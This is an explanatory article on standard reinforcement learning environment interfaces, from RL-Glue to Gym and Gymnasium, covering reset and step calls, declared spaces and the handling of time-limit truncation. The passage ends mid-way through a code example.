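# Standard environment interfaces in reinforcement learning: how they make training algorithms comparable

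## Why comparing learning algorithms needs a shared interface

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Researchers have devised many algorithms for this, and they find out which work better by running them on the same tasks. This requires an agreed way for the learning program and the task to exchange data. An environment interface provides one through a fixed set of calls and data formats, which the program uses to act on the task and receive observations and rewards. The best known today is Gymnasium, a Python library whose predecessors date back to the mid-1990s.

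### The parts of a learning task

Researchers have used a small task called Mountain Car since Andrew Moore introduced it in 1990. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to get out over the hill on the east side. Its engine is weaker than gravity on the slope, so full throttle from a standstill is not enough. The car has to back up the western slope first to gain momentum. White (2006) used this task to explain the field's vocabulary in *A Standard Benchmarking System for Reinforcement Learning*.

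The *environment* is the program that holds the task. Here it keeps track of the car's position and velocity and applies the physics. The *agent* is the program that chooses the actions and, during training, learns from the results. At every time step the agent sends an action (in one common version: full reverse, neutral or full forward). The environment answers with an *observation*, which here is the position and velocity, and a *reward*, which is a single number. In the common version the reward is −1 on every step until the car reaches the goal. One run of the task, from the car's placement in the valley to its arrival at the top, is an *episode*. An episode of T steps is a sequence of observations o, actions a and rewards r:

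o₀, a₀, r₁, o₁, a₁, r₂, …, a_{T−1}, r_T, o_T

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^{T−1}r_T

With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. A car that escapes in 120 steps has a return of −120 and one that needs 300 steps has −300, so the fastest escape has the highest return.

In Mountain Car the observation is the full state of the task. In many other tasks the agent sees only part of the state, such as when a robot's camera shows one side of a room. The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

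A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed. "Always full forward" is a policy, and a hopeless one. A *training algorithm* is the procedure that improves the policy from experience. Many training algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return still to come from each state s, and correct it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state one step later, r is the reward received on the way, and α sets the speed of learning. White calls this "updating a guess with a guess". The formula needs only a state, a reward and a next state from the environment, and any environment can supply these, or at least observations that stand in for the states. The same algorithm could therefore learn Mountain Car, a board game or a robot's gait, if somebody connects it to each one.

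### Why a file of data cannot be the benchmark

Comparing algorithms takes much less software in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, because researchers can use a fixed dataset. Everyone trains on the same examples and measures performance on the same test set, and nothing an algorithm does changes the data. White's model was the Machine Learning Repository of the University of California, Irvine, a public collection of datasets.

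In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the agent's own actions. Suppose someone records 10,000 steps of a Mountain Car driver who always presses forward. The file will contain many observations from the foot of the eastern slope and none from high on the western one. An agent that chooses to reverse needs the car's next position, which the file doesn't contain. A bigger file wouldn't solve the problem, because position and velocity are real numbers and no file can list the outcome of every action in every state. The benchmark therefore has to be a program that computes the outcome of any action from the equations of motion. Langford and Bagnell reached the same conclusion in *RLBench, a Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Suite*, a 2004 project in which each problem was a simulator with a standard interface.

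Some algorithms are also better than others at finding useful experience, and the comparison is meant to measure that difference. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) notes that Mountain Car is often hard to solve without a deliberate mechanism for exploration. If every algorithm received the same recording of a successful drive, the comparison would leave out the exploration that makes the task difficult.

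Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from logs alone, and Towers and colleagues point to Minari, a library that gives such logs a standard format. But the resulting policy may well choose actions that don't appear in the logs, so the direct way to score it is still to run it.

A running program is harder to share than a file. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that maintains Gymnasium, an environment has to run on the researcher's operating system and processor, work with current versions of its tools, be free of bugs, and have calls that fit the learning code. Researchers cannot easily fix problems in their own copies, because a comparison requires everyone to use the same version.

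### Two hundred connections or thirty

Without a standard, researchers wrote their own code to connect agents to environments. In *RL-Glue*, Tanner and White (2009) wrote that researchers were building agents and environments in incompatible frameworks, which made it slow, difficult and sometimes impossible to reproduce other people's work exactly. They argued that a journal article is the wrong medium for fully specifying an experiment, and that researchers need to share the code.

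Ten training algorithms and twenty environments make 200 pairs. If each algorithm has its own conventions for receiving data and each environment has its own for delivering them, researchers may have to write up to 200 custom connections. With a common interface, each algorithm and each environment needs one adapter to the agreed calls, which makes 30. In general, n algorithms and m environments need up to n × m connections without the interface and n + m adapters with it. The interface adds work for one algorithm and one environment (two adapters instead of one connection) and breaks even for two of each. It saves more work as the numbers grow. For example, adding an eleventh algorithm requires up to twenty new connections without the interface, but only one adapter with it.

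Both figures are idealised. An algorithm that can only choose from a short list of actions cannot drive a car with a continuous accelerator pedal, whatever the interface, so some of the 200 pairs are useless. The figure of 30 assumes that every task fits the common calls, but some do not.

Besides saving labour, a shared interface makes comparisons fairer, which is perhaps the more important benefit here. Programmers who write their own connecting code can make different choices. One rescales the rewards, another repeats each action for four steps, and a third cuts episodes off early. If algorithm A then beats algorithm B, the cause may be the connecting code. When all ten algorithms use the same adapter for an environment, any quirk in that adapter affects all of them. The algorithms' own adapters can still differ, so a shared interface reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

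RL-Interface, an early standard that Richard Sutton developed in 1995, had common calls between agent and environment but no module to run the experiment. According to White, users had to rewrite their experimental code for every agent–environment pair. White's solution was RL-Glue, which treats the experiment as a third program beside the agent and the environment. According to its website, RL-Glue was meant to let people plug in agents and environments without continually rewriting the code between them.

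Towers and colleagues list five prominent training libraries that work with Gymnasium: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, Tianshou, RLlib and Dopamine. Someone who builds a new simulator and writes one Gymnasium adapter for it can try algorithms from all five libraries, as long as the task suits those algorithms.

### Interface, benchmark suite and evaluation protocol

A dataset with a fixed test set settles several matters at once, and White notes that much of this happens implicitly. The file format determines how the algorithm and the problem communicate, the file's contents are the problem to be solved, and the test set largely determines how the algorithm is scored. In reinforcement learning, researchers have to agree on each of these separately.

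The environment interface specifies the calls. A *benchmark suite* specifies the tasks, as a named collection of environments. An *evaluation protocol* specifies how much training each algorithm gets, how its score is defined, and how many times to repeat the run with different seeds (a seed is the number that determines a run's random choices). White also calls RL-Glue a protocol, but in the sense of rules for communication between programs.

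Software packages can use the same interface calls and still implement a task differently. White searched for Mountain Car software and found five packages, only two of which were the same.

| Package | Start of an episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Random state | −1 per step |
| Massachusetts repository | Same as Sutton | Same as Sutton |
| CLS², from Osnabrück | Bottom of the valley, at rest | 0 per step; in the goal region, an amount that depends on the velocity |
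| Wingate | Middle of the valley, slightly negative velocity | 0 per step; +1 if the car stops at the top |
| Szepesvári | Middle of the valley, small random velocity | +1 past the top; −1 off the west end; 1 minus a function of the velocity for slowing just below the top; otherwise 0 |

These are different learning problems. Under Sutton's rewards, the best policy is to get over the hill as quickly as possible, whatever the car's speed at the top. Under Wingate's, a car that passes the top without stopping earns nothing, and an untrained agent may go a very long time before it sees a nonzero reward. All five packages could still implement the same calls, which would let one agent run on all of them without code changes, but a ranking that mixed their scores would mean very little.

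Even when researchers use the same task, they may evaluate algorithms differently. White reviewed seven well-known papers that used Mountain Car. Four plotted the average number of steps to the goal, while three presented the learned value function, which shows the agent's estimates but is hard to use for ranking algorithms. Even researchers who all count steps could disagree about what makes an algorithm better. White asks whether an algorithm that finds the best policy in 20 episodes is better than one that needs 2,000 episodes but runs in a thousandth of the time. The answer depends on whether experience or computing time is the scarce resource, which a shared interface cannot determine.

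*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two measures of a learning algorithm. Final performance is the average reward per episode once learning is complete. Sample complexity is the amount of experience needed to get there, for instance the number of episodes before the average passes a threshold, such as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. The paper argues that researchers should consider sample complexity as well, because anyone with enough computing power can raise final performance, which turns the comparison into one of hardware. It acknowledges that the thresholds were chosen ad hoc for each environment.

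By design, RL-Glue leaves the evaluation procedure to whoever writes the experiment. Its documentation gives a sample experiment that averages the return over 1,000 episodes and then over 100 independent runs, each starting with an untrained agent. Cutting the 1,000 episodes to 50 would favour algorithms that learn quickly at first, and could reverse the ranking without any change to the agent, the environment or the calls between them.

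OpenAI Gym combined a common interface, a collection of environments and a website with scoreboards under one name, so people easily confuse the three. "We tested it on Gym" could mean any of them. The scoreboards were not a full evaluation protocol. Brockman and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning has no hidden test set like those used in machine-learning contests, so a researcher can tune an algorithm to the tasks that produce its score. They asked users to submit a write-up with parameters and code, and hoped other researchers would judge whether users had tuned their algorithms this way.

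### From RL-Interface to Gymnasium

RL-Interface is usually dated to a 1996 publication by Sutton and Santamaria. It had versions in C, C++ and Lisp. White considered it mature software but found that researchers had little interest in a standard at the time. Several groups tried again in the following decade. The Osnabrück group's CLS² (2003) required agents and environments to be written in C++. RLBench avoided depending on one language by passing lines of text between programs, but Langford and Bagnell paused it when they ran out of time to work on it.

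RL-Glue lasted longer. Its *contributors history* dates the first release to 2005, a year before White's thesis, and the journal paper by Tanner and White followed in 2009. RL-Glue let agents and environments written in different programming languages work together, and the field's annual competition used it. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment, which turned a collection of Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning tasks. OpenAI Gym followed in 2016 and included those games along with simulated robots, board games and small control problems. Unlike RL-Glue, it specified only the environment's side of the exchange.

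Gym became the common standard but later lost its maintainers. According to the Farama Foundation, OpenAI put few resources into it after the first release, and by late 2020 nobody maintained it. OpenAI handed the code to outside volunteers in early 2021. By October 2022, Gym had more than 43 million installations, and over 32,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used it. The volunteers avoided starting over because so many people depended on the interface, though these figures show little about how well those people compared their algorithms. In October 2022, the volunteers announced Gymnasium, a renamed copy of Gym that they would continue to maintain. A project already on the latest version of Gym could switch by changing one import line. The last version in the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* is 0.26.2, from October 4, 2022.

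Gymnasium remains the maintained successor in 2026. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 1.0.0 ended the changes to the central calls in October 2024, and the newest release, 1.3.0 of April 22, 2026, mostly contains bug fixes and small additions. Towers and colleagues (2025) presented the library in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Language-model agents now have separate interfaces, including OpenEnv, which its maintainers describe in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026).

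## How reset, step and the declared spaces work

A training program interacts with a Gymnasium environment through two calls, `reset` and `step`. Each environment also declares an observation space and an action space, which describe the data that pass through those calls. In a small example task, a corridor has three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves left or right. Moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at cell 2. The best possible return is −2, from moving right twice.

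### One episode, call by call

The program first calls `reset()`, which puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation, here the number 0, and `info`, a dictionary of additional data. It returns no reward because the agent hasn't done anything yet. According to the Farama Foundation's reference page *Env*, `reset` takes two optional arguments: a seed for the random choices and `options`, whose contents depend on the environment. The corridor's author could use `options` to let researchers pick another starting cell.

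Each call to `step` takes one action, advances the task by one time step and returns five values: the next observation, the reward, `terminated`, `truncated` and `info`. The two flags report that the episode is over, either because of the state reached or for an outside reason such as a time limit. Before version 0.26, Gym had a single flag and returned four values, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains. The whole corridor episode looks like this:

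| Call | Observation | Reward | `terminated` | `truncated` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reset()` | 0 | | | |
| `step(right)` | 1 | −1 | false | false |
| `step(right)` | 2 | −1 | true | false |

The program must now call `reset` again before it can go on.

Each reward is for the move that produced it. The −1 in the last row arrives together with observation 2, but it is the reward for moving right from cell 1. A program that pairs it with cell 2 trains on the wrong data. This mistake is easy to make because numbering conventions differ. Brockman and colleagues number the first reward 0, after the action that earned it, while RL-Glue numbers it 1, after the observation that comes with it.

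The `info` dictionary is for debugging and logging. It may hold performance measures, the separate terms of the reward (a walking robot's speed bonus and energy penalty, say), or variables that the observation leaves out. If one algorithm's policy receives these hidden variables and another's doesn't, the comparison is unfair because the first is solving an easier task. The interface doesn't prevent this, and a comment in the sample loop of the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* even describes a policy that uses both the observation and `info`. Researchers who publish a comparison therefore need to report which `info` fields their agents used.

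### What a space declares

A space describes a set of valid values, and a program can inspect it before the first episode starts. The corridor's observation space is `Discrete(3)`, so each observation is one of three integers, and its action space is `Discrete(2)`. The Farama Foundation's *Fundamental Spaces* and *Composite Spaces* define Gymnasium's five fundamental spaces and five composite ones.

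| Space | Valid values | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | One integer out of n consecutive ones | Left or right in the corridor |
| Box | An array of numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit (either may be infinite) | Position and velocity in Mountain Car |
| MultiBinary | An array of zeros and ones | Ten switches |
| MultiDiscrete | Several integers, each with its own range | A game controller |
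| Text | A string with a limited length and character set | A typed command |
| Dict | Several values with names, each from its own space | A camera image and a robot's joint angles |
| Tuple | Several values in a fixed order, each from its own space | The same, without names |
| Sequence | Any finite number of values from one space | The objects currently in view |
| Graph | Nodes and edges that carry values | A road network |
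| OneOf | One value from exactly one of several spaces | Either press a button or turn a dial |

`Tuple` and `OneOf` are the two basic ways of combining spaces. A `Tuple` of `Discrete(2)` and `Discrete(3)` has 2 × 3 = 6 possible values, because each value contains one element from each space. A `OneOf` of the same two spaces has 2 + 3 = 5, because each value contains an element from only one of them. Towers and colleagues point out that programming languages build complex data types from the same two operations, products and sums.

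The same task often has more than one reasonable action space. The Farama Foundation's example for `MultiDiscrete` is a Nintendo controller with a direction pad and two buttons. The pad has five settings (none, up, right, down, left) and each button has two, so the space is `MultiDiscrete([5, 2, 2])` and the action [3, 1, 0] means "down, with button A pressed". A developer could also number all 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations and declare `Discrete(20)`. A network that scores every option needs 20 outputs for the flat version and only 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 for the `MultiDiscrete` version. But if the policy draws the three parts independently, it cannot mix "left with A" and "right with B" in equal shares without sometimes producing "left with B".

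Every space has a `sample` method, so a program can run a random agent on any environment without knowing anything about the task. Researchers often use a random agent's score as the zero point of a scale. When the action space is a Box, that score depends on the declared limits. If a number has both a lower and an upper limit, `sample` draws it uniformly between them. If it has no limits, `sample` uses a normal distribution, and if it has only one, an exponential distribution that starts at that limit. Two authors who implement identical physics but declare different limits for the accelerator can therefore get different random baselines.

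A space specifies the format of the data but not their meaning. `Discrete(3)` can describe reverse, neutral and forward in Mountain Car or three moves in a board game. The Farama Foundation warns that some wrappers (code around an environment that changes its inputs or outputs) assume action 0 means "do nothing". In Catch, an example task from the AI company DeepMind in which a paddle intercepts a falling ball, action 0 moves the paddle left and action 1 does nothing. A program that checked only the declared format would not detect the mismatch.

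### How a training library uses the spaces

Many training algorithms represent the policy as a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable weights. When the program builds the network, it fixes the number of inputs and outputs using the declared spaces, so nobody has to type them in for each task. For instance, a script from the CleanRL library on Hugging Face calculates the number of inputs by multiplying the dimensions of the observation array.

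In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The observation space is a Box of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action space is `Discrete(2)`. Stable Baselines3's *Policy Networks* shows that the library uses these spaces to build a policy network with four inputs and two outputs, and a second network whose single output estimates the value of the state. For PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, the default is two layers of 64 units between input and output, which gives CartPole's policy network 4,610 weights. The same code would build a policy network with 4,547 weights for Mountain Car, which has two observed numbers and three actions.

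Other spaces need conversion first. The library turns a discrete observation into a row of zeros with a single one, so cell 1 of the corridor becomes (0, 1, 0) and the network has three inputs. It passes images through a convolutional network, a type designed for pictures. For a Dict, the library compresses each image to 256 numbers, flattens everything else, and joins the results. An observation with one image and twelve joint angles becomes 268 numbers.

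A space can be valid in Gymnasium and still be unusable for a particular library. Stable Baselines3 accepts a Dict only if it has no further Dict inside, and it doesn't accept Tuple observations at all. The restrictions on actions matter more for comparisons. Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* lists 14 algorithms and the action spaces that each supports:

| Action space | Algorithms that support it | Among them |
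|---|---|---|
| Box | 11 of 14 | PPO, A2C, SAC, TD3, DDPG |
| Discrete | 9 of 14 | PPO, A2C, DQN |
| MultiDiscrete | 5 of 14 | PPO, A2C |
| MultiBinary | 5 of 14 | PPO, A2C |

DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, accepts five kinds of observation space but only Discrete actions. It computes a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value, which requires a finite list of actions. SAC, an algorithm popular for simulated robots, supports only Box actions. These two implementations therefore can't be compared directly on the same environment unless someone changes its action space, for example by limiting an accelerator pedal to five positions. This also changes the task, because the best policy may need a position between those five.

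A library may handle the same space differently for different algorithms. By default, Stable Baselines3 uses layers of 64 units for PPO, 256 for SAC, and 400 and 300 for TD3. When a continuous action falls outside its limits, PPO's code clips it to the nearest limit, while SAC and TD3 pass their actions through a smooth function that never exceeds the limits. A researcher who runs all three with default settings is therefore comparing these choices as well as the algorithms.

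A benchmark suite can narrow the variety by convention. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepMind's Control Suite, a set of tasks with simulated bodies. In all but one of its task families, every action is an array of numbers between −1 and 1. An algorithm that produces numbers in this range can control either a pendulum or a humanoid without rescaling them, and only the length of the array changes.

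### The calls as a mathematical model

Towers and colleagues define a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ) and match its parts to the interface:

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- μ is the probability distribution of the initial state.
- T(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from s to s′ with action a.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s) is the distribution of the observation in state s.

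`reset` draws a state s from μ and returns an observation drawn from O(s). `step(a)` draws the next state s′ from T(s, a), draws an observation from O(s′), and computes the reward R(s, a, s′). The action space is A and the observation space is Ω.

In the corridor, μ gives cell 0 a probability of 1, T moves the agent one cell, R is always −1, and the observation is the state. If the corridor were dark, the agent might observe 0 in both of the first two cells and 1 at the end. This would change Ω and O, but not S, A, T, R, μ or the calls. Nothing in the returned data would show that the two 0s came from different cells. The same interface serves fully and partially observed tasks, but a researcher has to learn from the documentation which kind a task is.

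The calls only partly match the model. An algorithm receives samples from T and R but cannot look up the probabilities, and no call returns the state. (A secondary Gymnasium interface called FuncEnv separates these functions.) The tuple has no counterpart to `info` or the end-of-episode flags. Neither the tuple nor the calls include the discount factor γ, so in Gymnasium each training algorithm sets its own. Two algorithms with different values of γ optimize somewhat different objectives on the same environment, even if the researcher later scores both by the plain sum of rewards.

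### Two algorithms, one stream of data

Q-learning and REINFORCE are two classic training algorithms that learn in quite different ways. Both can use the corridor episode above as it stands.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After every step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Let all estimates start at 0, with a learning rate α of 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1). After the first move the agent has r = −1, and both actions in cell 1 still have the value 0:

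Q(0, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.5

The second move ends the episode, so no further reward can follow and the maximum counts as 0:

Q(1, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.5

REINFORCE has no table of values. It adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π directly, and it waits until the episode is over because it needs the actual return G from each step onward. From cell 0 the agent collected −1 twice, so G = −2. From cell 1 it collected −1 once, so G = −1. For each of the two moves the algorithm then makes the correction

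θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Following the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes the chosen action more probable, and a negative G reverses the direction. If left and right start out equally likely in both cells, REINFORCE makes "right" less likely in each, with an update twice as large in cell 0.

Both algorithms have just responded to the best possible episode by lowering their preference for its moves, and they recover for different reasons. Q-learning now gives "right" a value of −0.5 and the untried "left" a value of 0, so an agent that always picks the higher value will try "left" and find that it is worse. In REINFORCE, longer episodes have returns of −3, −4 and lower, which reduce the probability of the moves that caused the delay more strongly, so "right" becomes more likely on average.

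The environment behaved the same way for both algorithms. Q-learning used each reward immediately and could then have discarded it, while REINFORCE had to store the whole episode. The two received the same data only in this first episode, because they will choose different moves after their corrections.

### Who runs the loop

A program has to call `reset` and `step` in the right order, pass the results to the agent and decide when to stop. RL-Glue and Gym assign this job to different programs.

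Tanner and White describe four programs: the agent, the environment, the experiment, and RL-Glue, which carries messages between the other three. In the corridor, the experiment program starts by calling `RL_start`. RL-Glue then calls the environment's `env_start`, receives observation 0, passes it to the agent's `agent_start`, and stores the action that `agent_start` returns. When the experiment program calls `RL_step`, RL-Glue passes the stored action to `env_step`, receives a reward of −1 and observation 1, and passes both to `agent_step`, which returns the next action. After the second move, the environment returns a special observation that marks the end, and RL-Glue calls `agent_end` with only the final reward. The agent never receives cell 2 as an observation, whereas a Gym environment returns it.

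In this design, the agent runs only when called, so one experiment program can work with every agent. The experiment program sets the number of steps, episodes and runs, and RL-Glue adds up the rewards, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's bookkeeping. The function `agent_init` must return the agent to its untrained state before each run, so that nothing learned in one run carries over to the next.

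In return, the programmer has to split the agent's algorithm into functions that match RL-Glue's calls. Q-learning fits easily, with one correction in each `agent_step`. REINFORCE fits too, if it stores the data and makes its corrections in `agent_end`. Algorithms designed to control when to collect data and when to stop and learn fit less easily. RL-Glue also describes the environment's data less strictly than Gymnasium does. Its task specification covers actions, observations and rewards, but the environment need not provide one and the agent may ignore it.

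RL-Glue can join the programs in two ways. In internal mode, they run as one program and communicate by function calls, which is fast but requires them all to be in Java or all in C/C++. In external mode, they run as separate programs, possibly in different languages, and exchange messages over network sockets. Tanner and White mention projects to connect a mobile robot and an Atari emulator this way. The messages add a delay to each step. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds would double the training time if a step otherwise takes 0.1 milliseconds, but would add only 1% if a step takes 10 milliseconds.

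Brockman and colleagues left the agent out of Gym's interface because they had two styles of agent in mind. An online agent receives the observation, the reward and the end signal at every step and learns immediately. In the batch style, the agent receives only the observation, while the surrounding algorithm collects the rewards separately and computes an update later. Gym accommodates both because the user writes the loop:

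```
obs, info = env.reset()
over = False
while not over:
    action = choose(obs)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    over = terminated or truncated
```

The current form of `step` returns five values. An online learner adds its correction inside the loop, and a batch learner adds it after the loop. Developers can organise their algorithm code however they like, which probably made Gym easier to adopt than RL-Glue.

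The drawback is that no common program controls the experiment. Each training library has its own loop, and small differences between loops affect the results. Stable Baselines3 lets the user request a number of training steps, but treats it as a minimum. PPO collects 2,048 steps by default before each update, so a request for 1,000 steps produces 2,048. DQN collects four at a time and stops at 1,000. The same request therefore gives PPO more than twice as much experience as DQN. An RL-Glue experiment program that calls `RL_step` 1,000 times gives every agent the same amount.

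Gym's first release partly made up for this with a monitor, on by default, that recorded every `step` and `reset`. Researchers could draw learning curves from these records, whichever loop had produced them. They can also write one evaluation loop and run trained policies from several libraries in it, since a policy only has to turn observations into actions, but each library still controls its own training.

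DeepMind's alternative to Gym, *dm_env* (2019), also specifies only the environment. Its calls resemble those in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), where `reset` and `step` both return a record called a `TimeStep`. The record contains the observation, the reward, a discount and a label, which is FIRST, MID or LAST. In the corridor, each label would appear once, in that order. The FIRST record has no reward or discount. An environment can declare the format of its observations, actions, rewards and discounts, while Gymnasium has spaces only for observations and actions. DeepMind also provides tests that check whether the labels come in a legal order and the data match their declared format.

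The discount in the record makes γ partly a property of the task, and Tassa and colleagues use the discount to distinguish between the ways an episode can end. DeepMind warns contributors that it is unlikely to accept changes to the interface because so much of DeepMind's research code depends on it. Gym's maintainers, by contrast, changed what `step` returns after years of wide use.

After an episode ends, Gymnasium requires a call to `reset`, whereas in dm_env the next call to `step` ignores its action and starts a new episode, so a program can call `step` indefinitely. This shortens the training loop, but DeepMind notes that environment developers sometimes forget the rule or find it awkward to implement, and in 2021 it added a ready-made class that handles it. The rule also means that counting calls to `step` overstates the agent's experience. In the corridor, it would do so by about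 half, because every new episode takes three calls, one to start and two to move.

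## How the interface reports the end of an episode

An episode of CartPole can end because the pole falls over, or because a time limit runs out while the pole is still upright. Gym originally used a single flag, `done`, for both events. Its old documentation listed failure, success and a fixed number of steps as reasons to set the flag. This is enough for deciding when to call `reset`, but an algorithm that estimates future rewards also needs to distinguish the two events. After a fall, the agent can earn no more reward, whereas with the pole still upright it would have kept earning reward if the episode had continued.

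### Why the two endings need different targets

When the pole falls, the episode ends by *termination*. Towers and colleagues model this as a move to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. If the episode ends because of the time limit or another condition outside the model, that is a *truncation*. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of another such condition.

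The difference matters for *bootstrapping*, the use of the next state's estimated value in the training target, as in Q-learning. The target y for the estimate v(s) is:

y = r, at a termination

y = r + γv(s′), at a truncation and at every step that doesn't end the episode

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step forever and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Every state is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit interrupts the robot, the correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a program that treats the time limit as a termination uses a target of 1.

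The error spreads to other steps because the robot usually cannot observe the time. It may be in the same state at step 10 and at the time limit, and the two visits produce contradictory targets. In the extreme case, the task has only one state. With a limit of T steps, one target in T is 1 and the others are 1 + 0.99V, so the estimate settles at their average:

V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V

This gives V ≈ 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 steps and 34 for 50 steps. The true value is 100 in each case. In a task with many states, the error varies from state to state and can change which action looks best.

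REINFORCE doesn't bootstrap, so the choice between the two targets doesn't apply to it. When an episode is truncated, its returns still leave out the rewards that would have come later.

### Tasks that end at the limit and tasks that don't

A time limit is sometimes part of the task itself. In a game that lasts exactly one minute, nothing after the minute counts, so the Farama Foundation classifies the end of the game as a termination. The agent then needs the remaining time in its observation, because the same position may require different moves with fifty seconds left than with one second left.

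*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-state task. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. If the episode lasts more than one step, an agent that cannot observe the time can do no better than stay in A.

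Other tasks have no natural end, and researchers impose a limit only to restart the agent from varied situations. In these tasks, the agent should ignore the limit and the algorithm should bootstrap when the episode stops. Control theorists had long known that an agent in a timed task needs to know how much time remains, but Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked this, including when they designed popular benchmarks. Their experiments showed how much mishandling time limits can harm learning.

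One experiment uses a grid with two goals. The top-right corner pays 50 and the bottom-left corner pays 20. Each move costs 1, and staying put costs nothing. Episodes start in a random cell and stop after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a goal. Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of Q-learning:

| Agent | Time limit treated as | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Termination, with the time hidden | Go to the nearest goal, even if there is too little time |
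| Time-aware | Termination, with the remaining time in the observation | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| With bootstrapping at the limit | Truncation | Go to the goal worth 50 |

The time-aware agent has the best policy for a game of three steps, and the bootstrapping agent has the best policy for a game without a time limit. The standard agent's policy is wrong for both. It incurs penalties for moving toward goals it cannot reach in time, and it goes to the smaller goal when a longer path would give more reward.

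The standard agent undervalues cells more than one move from the larger goal. A third of the training steps in those cells fall on the time limit, so only two thirds of the targets include the value of the next cell. The value of such a cell is therefore −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 times the value of the next cell on the way to the goal. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, and the value falls to 31.3 at two moves from the goal, 19.7 at three and 6.9 at five. With bootstrapping at the limit, the value at five moves is still 43.1. In a cell one move from the smaller goal and five from the larger, moving to the smaller goal is worth 19, so the standard agent takes it and the bootstrapping agent walks to the larger goal.

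### Timed races and endless hopping

Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks from Gym, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. They used ten seeds for each version and kept the default time limits, which were 50 steps for one task and 1,000 for the rest. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often improved at the same rate at first, but on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, the version without the time input then levelled off. As agents improve, they survive to the time limit more often, which makes the contradictory targets more frequent. With γ = 1, where distant rewards count in full, the version without the time input often got drastically worse.

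In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward by jumping. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit to gain distance, though the robot would fall immediately afterwards.

To train a robot that could hop indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues removed Gym's time-limit wrapper and changed PPO to bootstrap whenever they cut an episode off. An agent that trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a fuller comparison with training episodes of 300 steps, this version clearly outperformed standard PPO on Hopper and Walker2d.

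Treating a time limit as a termination can also distort experiments on experience replay, in which an algorithm stores old steps and trains on them again. Earlier work found that Q-learning on one gridworld deteriorated quickly as the store grew. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this with 30 seeds, but when they bootstrapped at the 200-step limit, learning was much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. How often an agent meets the time limit depends on its current behaviour, so stored steps that treat the limit as a termination soon become misleading. Someone who compared store sizes without knowing this would have attributed the poor results to experience replay instead of the incorrect targets.

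Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), however, found no visible effect from the handling of time limits, which they tested on five of the same control tasks as one of more than 50 design choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They attribute this to the high limit of 1,000 steps. The one-state calculation above fits this explanation, since its error is 9% at 1,000 steps and 33% at 200.

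However, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also used limits of 1,000 steps and found significant improvements from bootstrapping, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah. Both tasks were among the five that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, so the length of the limit cannot fully explain the different results. The algorithms may explain the rest. Andrychowicz and colleagues studied methods such as PPO, which learn mainly from newly collected data, while *Learning to Locomote* applied the correction to estimates of action values. A comparison is safer with the correct target, which takes almost no extra computation.

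### From four return values to five

Gym did provide the cause of an ending before version 0.26, in an entry of `info` called `TimeLimit.truncated`, but many programmers didn't know about it. On July 21, 2022, the maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial". According to the Farama Foundation, only the one from TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled time limits correctly. The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* called a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect for this reason. The mistake fits in one line:

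```
target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value        # wrong at a time limit
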